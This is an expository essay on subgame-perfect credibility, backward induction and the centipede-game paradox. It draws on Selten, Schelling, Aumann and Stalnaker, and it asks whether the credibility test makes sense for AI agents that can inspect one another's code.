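# Does subgame-perfect credibility make sense for mutually transparent AI reasoners?

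## Credible threats, backward induction and transparency

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A threat is credible, in the field's usual sense, if carrying it out would be the threatener's best move when the time came. A rational opponent should ignore any other threat. Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, turns this idea of credibility into a formal test. Economists and political scientists use it to rule out implausible predictions about bargaining, deterrence and market entry.

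Since the 1980s critics have objected that the credibility test rests on unsupported assumptions about what players would believe after a move that nobody expected. The players in that dispute were people, or idealised people, whose reasoning nobody else could inspect. But another party can sometimes copy a computer program, run it in advance or read its code. So it is an open question whether a test designed for opaque players makes sense for AI agents that can inspect one another's decision procedures.

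### The entry game

A firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent must either share the market, which gives each firm 1, or fight a price war, which gives each firm −1. In the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, the challenger may also be a politician competing for the leadership of a party or an animal competing for a mate.

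The payoffs represent everything a player cares about. If the incumbent enjoyed revenge, its payoff from fighting would include that enjoyment. Bonanno (2015) gives the example of two business partners dividing their assets. A junior partner who resents a 70–30 split may turn it down even though she loses $10,000, and this is rational if she prefers that outcome. Because her payoffs differ from those of a partner who cares only about money, she is playing a different game.

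A game tree shows who moves when. Each node is a point where one player has to move, each branch is a possible move, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. The entry game has two nodes: the entrant moves at the first, and the incumbent moves at the second if the entrant enters. Both firms see every earlier move, which game theorists call perfect information.

A strategy is a complete plan that names a move at every node where the player might have to choose. The incumbent's two strategies are "share if the entrant enters" and "fight if the entrant enters", and it has one of them even when the entrant stays out and the incumbent never moves. Its planned response is then off-path, meaning that it belongs to a part of the game the players do not expect to reach. In larger games a strategy also covers nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out, which looks redundant. Bonanno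 gives several ways to make sense of this. The player may be allowing for her own mistakes, she may be writing instructions for someone else to follow, or the "plan" may really be the opponent's belief about what she would do. An AI agent's program fits the second reading almost literally, but credibility depends on the third, the opponent's belief.

The strategies combine as follows, with the entrant's payoff first.

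| | Incumbent would share | Incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant enters** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. (Enter, share) is an equilibrium because the entrant would fall from 1 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent from 1 to −1 by fighting. (Stay out, fight) is also an equilibrium because the entrant would fall from 0 to −1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do when the entrant stays out. The other two combinations are not equilibria, since in each the entrant would gain by switching.

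The threat does not have to be certain. If the incumbent would fight with probability *p*, the entrant expects (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* from entering, which is no better than staying out when *p* is at least one half. Every such *p* gives another Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out.

These equilibria rely on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. If the entrant enters anyway, the incumbent gets 1 from sharing and −1 from fighting, so it will share. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, attributes the problem to the definition of Nash equilibrium, which requires strategies to be optimal at the beginning of the game but not during it. The threat to fight can be part of an equilibrium because the entrant stays out, so the incumbent never has to act on it.

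### Subgames and backward induction

Selten's remedy was subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In a game of perfect information, a subgame consists of a node and everything that follows it. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part that starts at the incumbent's node. In the second, only the incumbent moves, and its single best move is to share. The threat to fight is therefore not credible, and (enter, share) is subgame perfect but (stay out, fight) is not.

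Backward induction is the usual way to find subgame-perfect equilibria. It starts at a node after which the game ends, selects the best move for the player there, replaces the node with the resulting payoffs, and repeats until it reaches the beginning. In the entry game, the incumbent's node becomes (1, 1), so the entrant enters because that gives it 1 rather than 0. Apt and Simon (2022) prove in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* that for any finite game of this kind, the procedure yields all the subgame-perfect equilibria and nothing else. If, as in the entry game, no player who has to move is ever indifferent between two endings that are still possible, there is exactly one such equilibrium.

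For a threat to be credible, the threatened act must be a best move at the time, though other moves may be equally good. Apt and Simon discuss the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. A threat to reject an offer of zero is credible because the responder gets nothing either way, but a threat to reject an offer of one point is not, because the responder would do better by accepting.

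An example from Slantchev shows how much the test adds. A challenger may escalate a dispute; the defender then resists or gives in; if the defender resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. Without escalation both get 0. If the defender gives in, the challenger gets 10 and the defender −10; if the challenger backs down, the challenger gets −10 and the defender 10. If the challenger attacks, a weak challenger and the defender each get −12, whereas a tough challenger gets −1 and the defender −15. Leaving randomised strategies aside, both versions of the game have the same three Nash equilibria, but backward induction selects a different one in each. The weak challenger would rather back down (−10) than attack (−12), so the defender would resist and the challenger doesn't escalate. The tough challenger would rather attack (−1) than back down (−10), so the defender gives in and the challenger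 escalates.

These calculations assume that the players know certain things about each other. We can predict entry in the entry game if both players are rational and the entrant knows that the incumbent is. Longer games need longer chains of such knowledge, so theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Apt and Simon give the formal version, which goes back to the game theorist Robert Aumann. It starts with a set of possible states of the world, some of which each player cannot tell apart. A player knows a fact in a given state if the fact holds in every state that the player cannot distinguish from it. If *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which all players know *E*, then common knowledge of *E* holds in the states that belong to all of the sets *K*(*E*), *K*(*K*(*E*)),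 *K*(*K*(*K*(*E*))), and so on.

### From Schelling to Selten

The problem of credibility predates subgame perfection as a test for it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguished two sorts of threat. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked may only be describing their own incentives. But people also threaten acts they would have no incentive to perform, such as massive retaliation for a small encroachment. These threats are useless unless the threatener can "rearrange or display" their incentives so that they would have reason to carry out the threat. Schelling's answer was commitment, an arrangement that fixes a later choice in advance, regardless of what would be best when the time comes. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it or forfeit $5,000. Once the seller learns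 of the bet, he can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The incumbent can copy this. Suppose it signs a contract that makes it pay 3 to a third party if it ever shares the market. Sharing is now worth 1 − 3 = −2 to the incumbent and fighting is worth −1, so the threat passes the test. The entrant stays out, the incumbent collects its 2, and the third party is never paid. Any forfeit above 2 would work. Schelling also saw that the other side can offer the third party a modest sum to release the committed player, so the device works best when the third party is hard to reach. A weaker commitment may also be enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes a case with two countries in which a promise to mobilise with sufficiently high probability deters the rival. In the entry game, a commitment to fight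 with any probability above one half would deter the entrant.

None of this conflicts with subgame perfection. The contract changes the tree, and the test then gives a different verdict on a different game.

Selten had read Schelling. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, notes that most game theorists of the 1950s used models that left out the timing of moves, and that Selten remarked in 1964 that the cooperative theory of the day assumed away the problem of commitment. Selten defined subgame perfection a year later, in a German-language paper on oligopoly. He later wrote, in a remark that Econlib quotes, that he had not suspected others would cite the paper almost exclusively for this definition. He originally called such equilibria "perfect", but in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he judged the word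 premature, because the definition did not remove every difficulty about unreached parts of a game. He renamed the concept "subgame perfect" to make room for a stricter one that allows for small mistakes.

### Grades of transparency

Now suppose the two firms are AI agents. Transparency is the degree to which one agent can learn another's decision procedure. At different grades of transparency, the entrant can learn quite different things about the incumbent's off-path move.

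Suppose the entrant has a good model of the incumbent: it has watched the incumbent, or agents like it, and can predict its behaviour fairly well. People are often in this position with one another. The entrant should enter if it puts the chance of a fight below one half. But if the threat has always worked, nobody has ever entered, so the entrant has never seen the incumbent respond to entry. It has to extrapolate from other situations or from the incumbent's incentives, and extrapolating from incentives means using backward induction again.

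Suppose the entrant can simulate the incumbent by running a copy of it. The entrant gives the copy an invented history in which entry has already happened and watches how it responds. This lets the entrant observe an off-path move without actually entering. However, the simulation covers only the histories the entrant tries, and an incumbent that randomises must be run many times. The copy must also be unable to tell the trial from the real market, or the incumbent could fight in the trial but share the market after a real entry. And if the incumbent decides by simulating the entrant, each simulation may start another, so that neither agent ever reaches a decision.

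An entrant that reads the incumbent's source code sees the decision rule itself, for all histories at once. It can tell a program that contains the instruction "if entry, fight" from one that compares payoffs and picks the larger, even if the two have behaved identically so far. But computability theory rules out a general method for working out what an arbitrary program will do. Even with every parameter of a large neural network, the entrant may have no practical way to predict its response except to run it.

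The entrant needs to know that the code it reads is the code that runs. An incumbent could publish a program that fights and run another that shares, or it could run the published program until the entrant enters and then replace it. If it can replace the program at that point, it again has an incentive to share, because sharing then yields 2 more than fighting. Without assurance that the published code is what runs, publishing it is not much better than a verbal promise. Schelling described the same requirement for human negotiators, who gain power from instructions that are difficult or impossible to change only if the other side can see both the instructions and their inflexibility. He also mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. A thief who doubts the sign will threaten the driver anyway.

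Transparency can also be one-way or mutual. If the entrant cannot read the incumbent's code, an incumbent that locks itself into fighting has, in Schelling's terms, surrendered flexibility for no purpose. If each can read the other's code, the entrant can counter by adopting a program that enters no matter what. Schelling noted that nobody can deter a person who is already committed. If both agents bind themselves before either has read the other's code, each gets −1.

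### Two questions

Suppose the entrant has read the incumbent's program, verified that this program will run, and found that it fights entry. The entrant should then stay out, since it gets 0 by staying out and −1 by entering. But fighting would still be the worse move for the incumbent after entry, so the threat is not credible in the standard sense, even though the entrant can be certain that the incumbent would carry it out.

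One response is that somebody chose the program earlier, and the tree should include that choice. On this view, the incumbent has no decision left to make after entry in the larger tree, so the program is a commitment like the contract above and the test still holds. Another response is that the program *is* the incumbent and does decide after entry, so the test's prediction about what it will do is false. The payoffs alone do not determine which description is right.

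The question about credibility for transparent agents therefore has two parts. The first is whether the test is well founded for any reasoners at all. In the entry game it looks harmless, because the incumbent moves only once and has done nothing odd beforehand. In longer games, such as the centipede game, backward induction relies on predicting what players will do after they have made a move that the same theory says they would never make. Apt and Simon report that Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome, and that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker then built a model in which it does not; this disagreement arises whether or not the players are computers.

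The other part of the question is whether transparency changes the answer. It could support the test, because an agent that can read the code of a player who has just made a surprising move may be able to find out why. That would supply the beliefs that critics say the test takes for granted. Transparency could also make the test irrelevant, if the entrant is deterred by the content of the incumbent's program rather than by the incumbent's incentives after entry.

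## The backward induction paradox

*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced the centipede game, the usual example of a longer game in which backward induction is hard to defend. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Their combined payoff grows each time one of them continues, but a player who continues gets less than by stopping if the other player stops on the next turn.

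### The centipede game

*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) uses a version with three moves. Player 1 either stays out, which ends the game, or goes in. If player 1 goes in, player 2 can stop the game or continue. If player 2 continues, player 1 also chooses whether to stop or continue, and the game ends either way.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
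|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 goes in, player 2 stops | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1 goes in, player 2 continues, player 1 stops | 4 | 2 |
| Player 1 goes in, both continue | 3 | 5 |

In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) describes a game with these payoffs, except that the second player always gets one dollar more. Ann starts with a stack of $2 and a stack of $1. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller, or pass both to him. If she passes, an umpire adds $2 to the larger stack, and Bob can either take $4 and leave her $1 or pass the stacks back. If he passes, the umpire adds $2 to the smaller stack, and Ann can either take $4 and leave him $3 or pass again. If she passes, the umpire adds $2 to the larger stack and Bob has to take it, which gives him $6 and her $3.

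Backward induction starts at the last node, where player 1 would stop to get 4 rather than 3. Player 2 would therefore stop at the middle node to get 3 rather than 2. Player 1 expects this, and so stays out to get 2 rather than 1. Yet both players would be better off if they continued to the end.

Rosenthal thought that players should treat such games like one-person decision problems, by assigning a subjective probability to every later choice and working backwards using those probabilities. On this approach, a little trust is enough to overturn the prediction. Suppose player 1 has gone in, and player 2 thinks that player 1 would continue at the last node with probability *q*. Stopping gives player 2 a certain 3. Continuing gives 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q* on average, so player 2 does at least as well by continuing if *q* is at least 1/3.

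Player 1 can make a similar calculation at the start. Let *r* be the probability that player 2 would continue. If player 1 goes in and plans to stop at the last node, the expected payoff is 4*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r*. Staying out gives 2, so going in is at least as good if *r* is at least 1/3, even for a player 1 who is self-interested and understands the game.

### The argument against backward induction

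If the players are certain of each other's rationality, *q* is zero, so *r* is zero too. The critics ask whether *q* would still be zero in the three-move game after player 1 had gone in.

1. Player 1 is rational, and so would stop at the last node.
2. Player 2 is rational and knows this about player 1, and so would stop at the middle node.
3. Player 1 knows this about player 2, and so stays out. Play never reaches the middle node.
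4. If play did reach the middle node, player 2 would have seen player 1 make a move that steps 1 to 3 rule out. At least one of the assumptions behind those steps would have to be false.
5. But step 2 relied on those assumptions at that very node. Player 2 would now have grounds to doubt them, and could reasonably think that player 1 might continue again, with a probability of 1/3 or more.
6. Player 1 can foresee this. Going in may then be worthwhile after all, and step 3 loses its support.

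According to Asheim and Brunnschweiler, Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny introduced this paradox in the 1980s: a deviation from backward induction provokes a reaction that makes the deviation profitable.

Step 5 is the most delicate. Player 2 can tell from the surprise that something is wrong with the assumptions, but not what. Sugden's (1991) survey of rational choice theory lists three possibilities: player 1 may be irrational, may believe that player 2 is irrational, or may believe that player 2 doubts player 1's rationality. Only an irrational player 1 might continue at the last node. A rational player 1 who hopes to exploit player 2 will stop there, so player 2 should stop first in that case. Player 2 is therefore not obliged to continue after player 1 goes in, but the critics need only the weaker claim that continuing would be reasonable.

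Doubt about player 1's rationality can also undermine itself. If going in is a clever move for a rational player, it is no longer good evidence of irrationality, and player 2 has less reason to continue. But if player 2 then stops, going in is a mistake and again suggests that player 1 is irrational.

Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, traces the objection to two expectations that backward induction seems to require of the players. The first is that everyone would act rationally at every node that play could in principle reach. The second is that everyone would keep expecting this whatever happens, even at nodes that only irrational play could reach. Both expectations look unreasonable after a long run of irrational moves.

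Sugden raises a further problem with calling staying out rational. In expected utility theory, a rational player compares what each available move would bring, so player 1 has to ask what would happen after going in. Sugden argues that this question has no answer under common knowledge of rationality, because player 2 would first have to explain why player 1 went in, and the assumption leaves no possible explanation. Sugden accepts every step of the backward-induction proof but concludes that in some games we cannot assume common knowledge of rationality.

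Replacing knowledge with belief removes part of the problem, since beliefs can turn out to be false and players can then revise them. Sugden therefore considers players who share a belief in one another's rationality for as long as nothing contradicts it. One can still prove that the first player stops at once. In Sugden's own centipede game, the second player can take 10 by stopping, or continue and receive 9 if the first player then stops and 19 if not. Continuing is worth 9 + 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that the first player would continue irrationally at the end. So if the first player rationally stops at once, the first player must believe that the second player would put *p* at no more than 0.1. (In the game above, the corresponding limit is 1/3.)

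This result is strange because it restricts what people may believe about irrational players, even though every premise was about rational ones. Sugden argues that the assumption of common belief contains a hidden theory of irrational behaviour. This matters for the credibility test because subgame perfection treats player 2's plan to stop as the only believable one. Whether that plan is a best response depends on a belief that the payoffs do not determine.

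### Inconsistent, or merely not implied

Some critics conclude that common knowledge of rationality is inconsistent with reaching certain nodes. Others say only that it does not imply backward induction.

Bicchieri (1989), in *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction*, makes the stronger claim that a contradiction follows if players are rational and have common knowledge of the theory of the game. However, she holds that there is no inconsistency if the players have only the minimum of beliefs that backward induction needs. In the three-move game, suppose player 2 knows that player 1 is rational but does not know what player 1 expects. If player 1 goes in, player 2 can suppose that player 1 hoped player 2 would continue, and will stop, as backward induction predicts. With common knowledge, player 2 also knows that player 1 foresaw the stop. No rational player would then have gone in,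 so player 2 can no longer make sense of the situation.

Basu is also on this side, and in *On the Non-existence of a Rationality Definition for Extensive Games* (1990) he locates the fault in the idea of rationality itself.

Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, shows that in a particular game of perfect information, rationality cannot be common belief throughout every possible play. He also argues that when common belief in rationality can break down during play, playing contrary to subgame perfection can be perfectly rational, even if it holds at the start.

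Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) used the centipede game to question whether backward induction is rational, without relying on a contradiction. His *Rationality and Backward Induction* later restated the point. A rational player follows the predicted path because of what would happen if they left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality. Any adequate model of a player must therefore allow for both rational and irrational behaviour.

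Binmore also defends a Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection rejects. In it, player 1 stays out for certain, while player 2 plans to continue with probability 1/3. With the payoffs above, player 1 would then expect 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 from going in, the same as from staying out. Player 2's plan does not lower player 2's payoff, because play never reaches the middle node. The equilibrium has the same form as those in the entry game where the incumbent would fight with probability *p*, and backward induction excludes it for the same reason. But player 2's plan is a good response to a player 1 who might continue again, while the incumbent's plan to fight is a bad response to any entrant.

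Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden (1989) found it implausible that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would defect in every round, as backward induction implies if they know how many rounds there will be. In each round, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. By backward induction, they would defect in the last round, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating in the one before, and so on back to the first. In Pettit and Sugden's view, a player might cooperate early on to signal a willingness to do so later, and both might then play tit-for-tat for a while, each copying the other's previous move.

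Brandenburger gives an exact example of rational players departing from backward induction. In the coin game, Ann is certain that Bob will pass, so she plans to pass first and take the larger stack on her second turn, for $4. Brandenburger calls this plan a bluff. Ann thinks Bob sees a one-half chance that she will pass twice, so that he expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = $4.50 from passing, more than the $4 he can take at once. But Bob is certain that she will take the stack on her second turn, so he takes the $4 and she gets $1. Both are rational, and each believes that the other is, but Ann does not believe that Bob believes she is rational.

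Brandenburger also shows that even with the missing levels added, so that there is full common belief in rationality, backward induction does not follow if we describe beliefs by ordinary probabilities, which leave open what a player thinks after an event of probability zero. Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul likewise report in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction.

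The weaker claim is harder to dismiss. Someone can escape the contradiction by insisting that if rationality is common knowledge, player 1 does not go in and player 2 has nothing to explain. Sugden likewise points out that the conclusion that player 1 stays out does not falsify the earlier statements about what would happen later, because a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. But a player deciding whether to go in still needs to know what would happen if they did.

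### What the defenders reply

Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, holds that the critics have misread the assumptions about rationality and information. They read them in the indicative, as statements about how the players are and what they believe. Sobel proposes to read them in the subjunctive, so that the players would be rational, and would still trust one another's rationality, even if play had gone differently. Player 2 would then still trust player 1's rationality after a surprising move, and the backward-induction argument works again.

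This repairs the argument by turning the expectation that Rabinowicz calls questionable into a premise. That is fine for describing ideal players, but it helps less in judging whether a threat is credible, since a player who always explains away evidence of irrationality may be making a mistake. Sobel accepts that the argument has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, maintain that the backward induction argument is valid in centipede games and that the game will end at the first move. Rabinowicz had earlier defended backward induction for what he calls BI-terminating games, such as the centipede, in which the recommended move at every node ends the game. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, derives the same outcome from common knowledge that players will choose rationally at the nodes they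 actually reach. However, Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, criticizes Aumann's better-known general argument of 1995.

The two sides disagree about whether the premises could hold and what those premises imply about unreached nodes. They don't really disagree about validity, since Sugden also derives the early stop from common knowledge of rationality. Even a successful proof that player 1 stays out would not settle the question of credibility, which depends on how player 2 would respond if player 1 did not stay out. Player 1 also stays out in Binmore's equilibrium, where player 2 might well continue.

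### Why somebody has to move twice

Player 2 learns something from player 1's first move because player 1 will move again. Asheim and Brunnschweiler show this by having a new player 3 replace player 1 at the last node. The tree is unchanged, and so are the incentives, because players 1 and 3 receive the same payoffs in every outcome. But player 2 now need not infer anything about player 3 from a foolish opening move by player 1.

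To make this precise, Asheim and Brunnschweiler give each player a ranked list of probability distributions. The player relies on the first distribution until an observation contradicts it, and then turns to the next. This allows a player to give an action probability zero while still regarding it as possible. They make three assumptions about the players and suppose that the players commonly believe them:

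- Players are rational: they maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs.
- Players are cautious: they treat every strategy of the others as possible.
- Players have independent beliefs: they learn nothing about one opponent by watching another.

In the split game, these assumptions eliminate strategies in three rounds. Player 3 will stop, because stopping is never worse than continuing and is better if play reaches the last node. Player 2 then expects player 3 to stop, whatever player 1 has done, and so stops too. Player 1 foresees this and stays out, which is the backward induction outcome.

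With the original two players, the elimination stops after one round. It removes player 1's plan to go in and continue at the end, because going in and then stopping is never worse. But player 2 can still have beliefs that justify continuing. For example, player 2 may at first be certain that player 1 will stay out, but have a second distribution that gives 1/3 each to staying out, going in and then stopping, and going in and then continuing. If player 1 goes in, player 2 has to use the second distribution, which then gives a one-half chance that player 1 will continue. Continuing is therefore worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5 to player 2, more than the 3 from stopping.

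So a rational player 2 may continue, and a rational player 1 may go in. Three outcomes are possible: player 1 stays out, player 2 stops, or player 1 stops at the last node. The players never reach (3, 5), because a rational and cautious player 1 does not continue at the last node. Player 2 may think player 1 could continue there, but only after an unexpected move.

If every player moves only once, and no player is indifferent between outcomes that their own choice could bring about, only the backward-induction strategies survive the procedure. The entry game meets these conditions, so the paradox does not change its backward-induction solution. When some player moves more than once, other outcomes can survive, though not in every game.

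The assumption of independent beliefs is essential. If player 2 suspects that players 1 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes, a surprising move by player 1 is evidence about player 3, and continuing can again be reasonable. Asheim and Brunnschweiler note that game theorists disagree about whether to require independence. Independence would be a poor assumption if players 1 and 3 were copies of the same program.

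Selten's stricter 1975 concept, which allows for small mistakes, recovers backward induction in a similar way. Asheim and Brunnschweiler explain that it treats a player who moves at several nodes as several separate players, so a mistake at one node gives no reason to expect another at the next. Sugden regards this as a possible theory of irrational behaviour, but not a psychologically convincing one.

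### Reputation is a different explanation

The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson had already shown in 1982 that, despite the backward induction argument, cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be rational if one player might be committed to tit-for-tat. In the same year, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, applied the idea to Selten's chain-store game, in which one incumbent faces a series of entrants. By backward induction, the incumbent will share every market. But if the entrants think it might be "tough", it can gain by fighting early to build a reputation.

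In these models the doubt is there from the beginning. Suppose player 2 in the three-move centipede thinks there is a 10% chance that player 1 is a persistent type who always continues, and a 90% chance that player 1 is an ordinary player with the payoffs above. If ordinary players always went in, player 2 would learn nothing from the move, so the chance of facing a persistent type would still be 10%. That is below the threshold of 1/3, so player 2 would stop. If ordinary players never went in, player 2 would assume that anyone who did was a persistent type and would continue, but then ordinary players would want to go in.

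In equilibrium, an ordinary player 1 goes in with probability 2/9. Player 2 sees player 1 go in with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. Persistent types account for 0.1 of that, or one third, which makes player 2 indifferent. Player 2 continues with probability 1/3, which makes an ordinary player 1 indifferent as well.

More generally, if the initial probability *ε* of a persistent type is below 1/3, ordinary players go in with probability 2*ε*/(1 − *ε*). As *ε* shrinks towards zero, ordinary players almost always stay out, but player 2 would still continue with probability 1/3. The limit is the equilibrium Binmore defends, not the subgame-perfect one. This fits his view that there is no sharp break between perfect common knowledge of rationality and a slightly weaker assumption.

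The backward induction paradox does not depend on the initial 10% or any other positive probability. Asheim and Brunnschweiler emphasise that the players may start by giving irrationality a probability of zero, as long as they do not treat it as impossible. Stipulating that the players begin with full confidence in each other therefore does not answer the critics. But with a starting probability of zero, the rule that produced the numbers in the reputation model no longer works. In that model, player 2 calculates the chance of a persistent type by dividing 0.1 by 0.3. When the persistent type and the move both have probability zero, the same calculation divides zero by zero, so player 2 needs another basis for deciding what to believe.

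## Does common knowledge of rationality imply backward induction?

Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, and again in *Belief revision in games* (1998), proved that players can have common knowledge of rationality and not reach it. Both results are correct. Halpern (2000), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, built a model in which both hold, and found that Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about what it means to say that a player *would* choose rationally at a node that play never reaches.

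A game with three moves is enough to illustrate the argument. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. At each node, the player can go down, which ends the game, or across.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes down at node 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob goes down at node 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann goes down at node 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both go across throughout | 3 | 3 |

Ann and Bob get the same payoff in every outcome. At node 3, Ann would go across to get 3 rather than 0. Bob would therefore go across at node 2 to get 3 rather than 1, and Ann would go across at node 1 to get 3 rather than 2. Under backward induction, the first player in the centipede game stops at once, but here both players keep going.

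### Aumann's theorem

In Aumann's model, each player has a partition, which groups the possible states of the world into cells. A player cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Each state assigns a strategy to every player. Players know their own strategies, so a player's strategy is the same throughout each of their own cells.

Aumann then defines what it is to be rational at a single node. A player's conditional payoff at a node is what the player would get if the game started there and everyone followed their strategies. The player is irrational at the node if they know that some other strategy would give them a higher conditional payoff, which means that it does so in every state in their cell. Otherwise they are rational. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, write this as a condition on every alternative strategy *t*: the player's cell must contain at least one state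 *w*′ for which

*h*(*s*(*w*′)) ≥ *h*(*t*, *s*₋(*w*′)).

Here *h* is the player's conditional payoff at the node, *s*(*w*′) is everyone's strategies in *w*′, and *s*₋(*w*′) is the other players' strategies in *w*′.

This definition of rationality is weak. It involves no probabilities, and players count as rational unless they are sure that something else would be better. Deriving backward induction from such a weak assumption about choice makes the theorem stronger.

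The theorem covers games in which no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. It assumes common knowledge that every player is rational at each of their nodes. The proof goes as follows in Ann and Bob's game.

1. At node 3, Ann gets 3 by going across and 0 by going down, whatever Bob's strategy is. If she is rational there, her strategy is to go across.
2. Bob knows that Ann is rational at node 3, so she goes across there in every state in his cell. He knows that going across at node 2 would give him 3 and going down would give him 1. If he is rational there, his strategy is to go across.
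3. Ann knows that Bob is rational at node 2, and that he knows she is rational at node 3. She therefore knows that going across at node 1 will give her 3 rather than 2, and she goes across.

Longer games need longer chains of knowledge, which common knowledge supplies. To prove the general case, suppose that wherever rationality is common knowledge, everyone's strategies follow backward induction at all the nodes after some node *v*. When rationality is common knowledge, the player at *v* knows that it is, and so knows that play after any move at *v* would follow backward induction. A strategy with a different move at *v* from the backward-induction one would therefore do worse in every state the player considers possible, and the player would be irrational to have it.

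The theorem's validity is not in doubt, since Capretta proved it in the proof checker Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*. Aumann also showed that every game of perfect information has a model in which rationality is common knowledge, which seems to answer critics who call the assumption inconsistent. But Beckmann (2005) points out in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* that this model has only one state, in which everybody follows backward induction. It therefore cannot represent what the other players would think if somebody made a different move.

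### Nodes that play does not reach

Aumann calls players substantively rational if they choose rationally at all their nodes, including those they know play will not reach. Players are materially rational if they choose rationally at the nodes that play reaches.

The distinction between material and substantive rationality matters in the entry game. In a model with a single state, suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight if it entered. The entrant is rational, because it knows that entering would lead to a fight. The incumbent never moves, so it is materially rational by default. Since there is only one state, the players' material rationality is common knowledge, yet the threat still deters entry. But the incumbent is not substantively rational, because it would do better by sharing at its own node. In this game, requiring the incumbent to be substantively rational amounts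 to requiring its threat to be credible in the standard sense.

Aumann, quoted by Beckmann, explains why players should have to be rational even at nodes they know they will never see. He imagines that each player programs an automaton for each of their nodes before the game starts. The player must program each one as if play were going to reach it, and may not use earlier moves as an excuse for a bad choice. The players program using only what they know before anyone has moved, so no move has surprised them yet.

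Aumann sees no harm in this. He argues that players know at least as much when their turn comes as they did at the start, so a player who is rational given their later knowledge is also rational given their earlier knowledge. Beckmann objects that this holds only if play reaches the node in a way that the player thought possible. If play reaches a node that the player knew it would not reach, something the player "knew" was false, and we can't assume that the rest of their knowledge is intact.

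### The centipede game without unreached nodes

Aumann's 1998 note on the centipede game avoids the problem by assuming only common knowledge, at the start, that the players will choose rationally at the nodes they actually reach. In the proof, he considers how far play can get in any state where this assumption holds, rather than working backwards from what would happen later.

Suppose that in some state of the three-move centipede, play reaches the last node. Player 1 is rational there, and so stops to get 4 rather than 3. Player 2 knew at the middle node that player 1 would do this, but continued anyway and got 2 instead of 3. That was irrational, which contradicts the assumption that players are rational at every node that play reaches. So play never reaches the last node.

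Now suppose play reaches the middle node in some state. Since play never gets any further, player 2 stops and player 1 gets 1. Player 1 knew this before going in and could have had 2 by staying out, which is again a contradiction. So player 1 stays out.

This proof does not depend on what player 2 would think if player 1 unexpectedly went in, which is the question the critics raise. Aumann had already called their argument unsound in 1995 and again in a 1996 reply to Binmore, but the new proof avoids that dispute, at least for the centipede game.

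The proof does require a change in the definition of rationality. The 1995 definition judges a choice by what the player knows at the start, whereas the new proof needs to judge it by what the player knows on reaching the node. Aumann shows why with three states:

- In state α, player 1 goes in and would stop at the last node, and player 2 continues.
- In state β, player 1 stays out but would continue at the last node, and player 2 would continue.
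- In state γ, player 1 stays out but would continue at the last node, and player 2 would stop.

Player 1 cannot tell β from γ, and player 2 cannot tell α from β. In α, player 2 continues and gets 2 instead of 3. This is not irrational by the 1995 definition, because at the start player 2 thinks the state may be β, where continuing would lead to 5. But player 1 stays out in β, so player 2 can rule out β once play reaches the middle node. In this example, it is common knowledge that everyone is materially rational by the 1995 definition, yet play reaches the last node.

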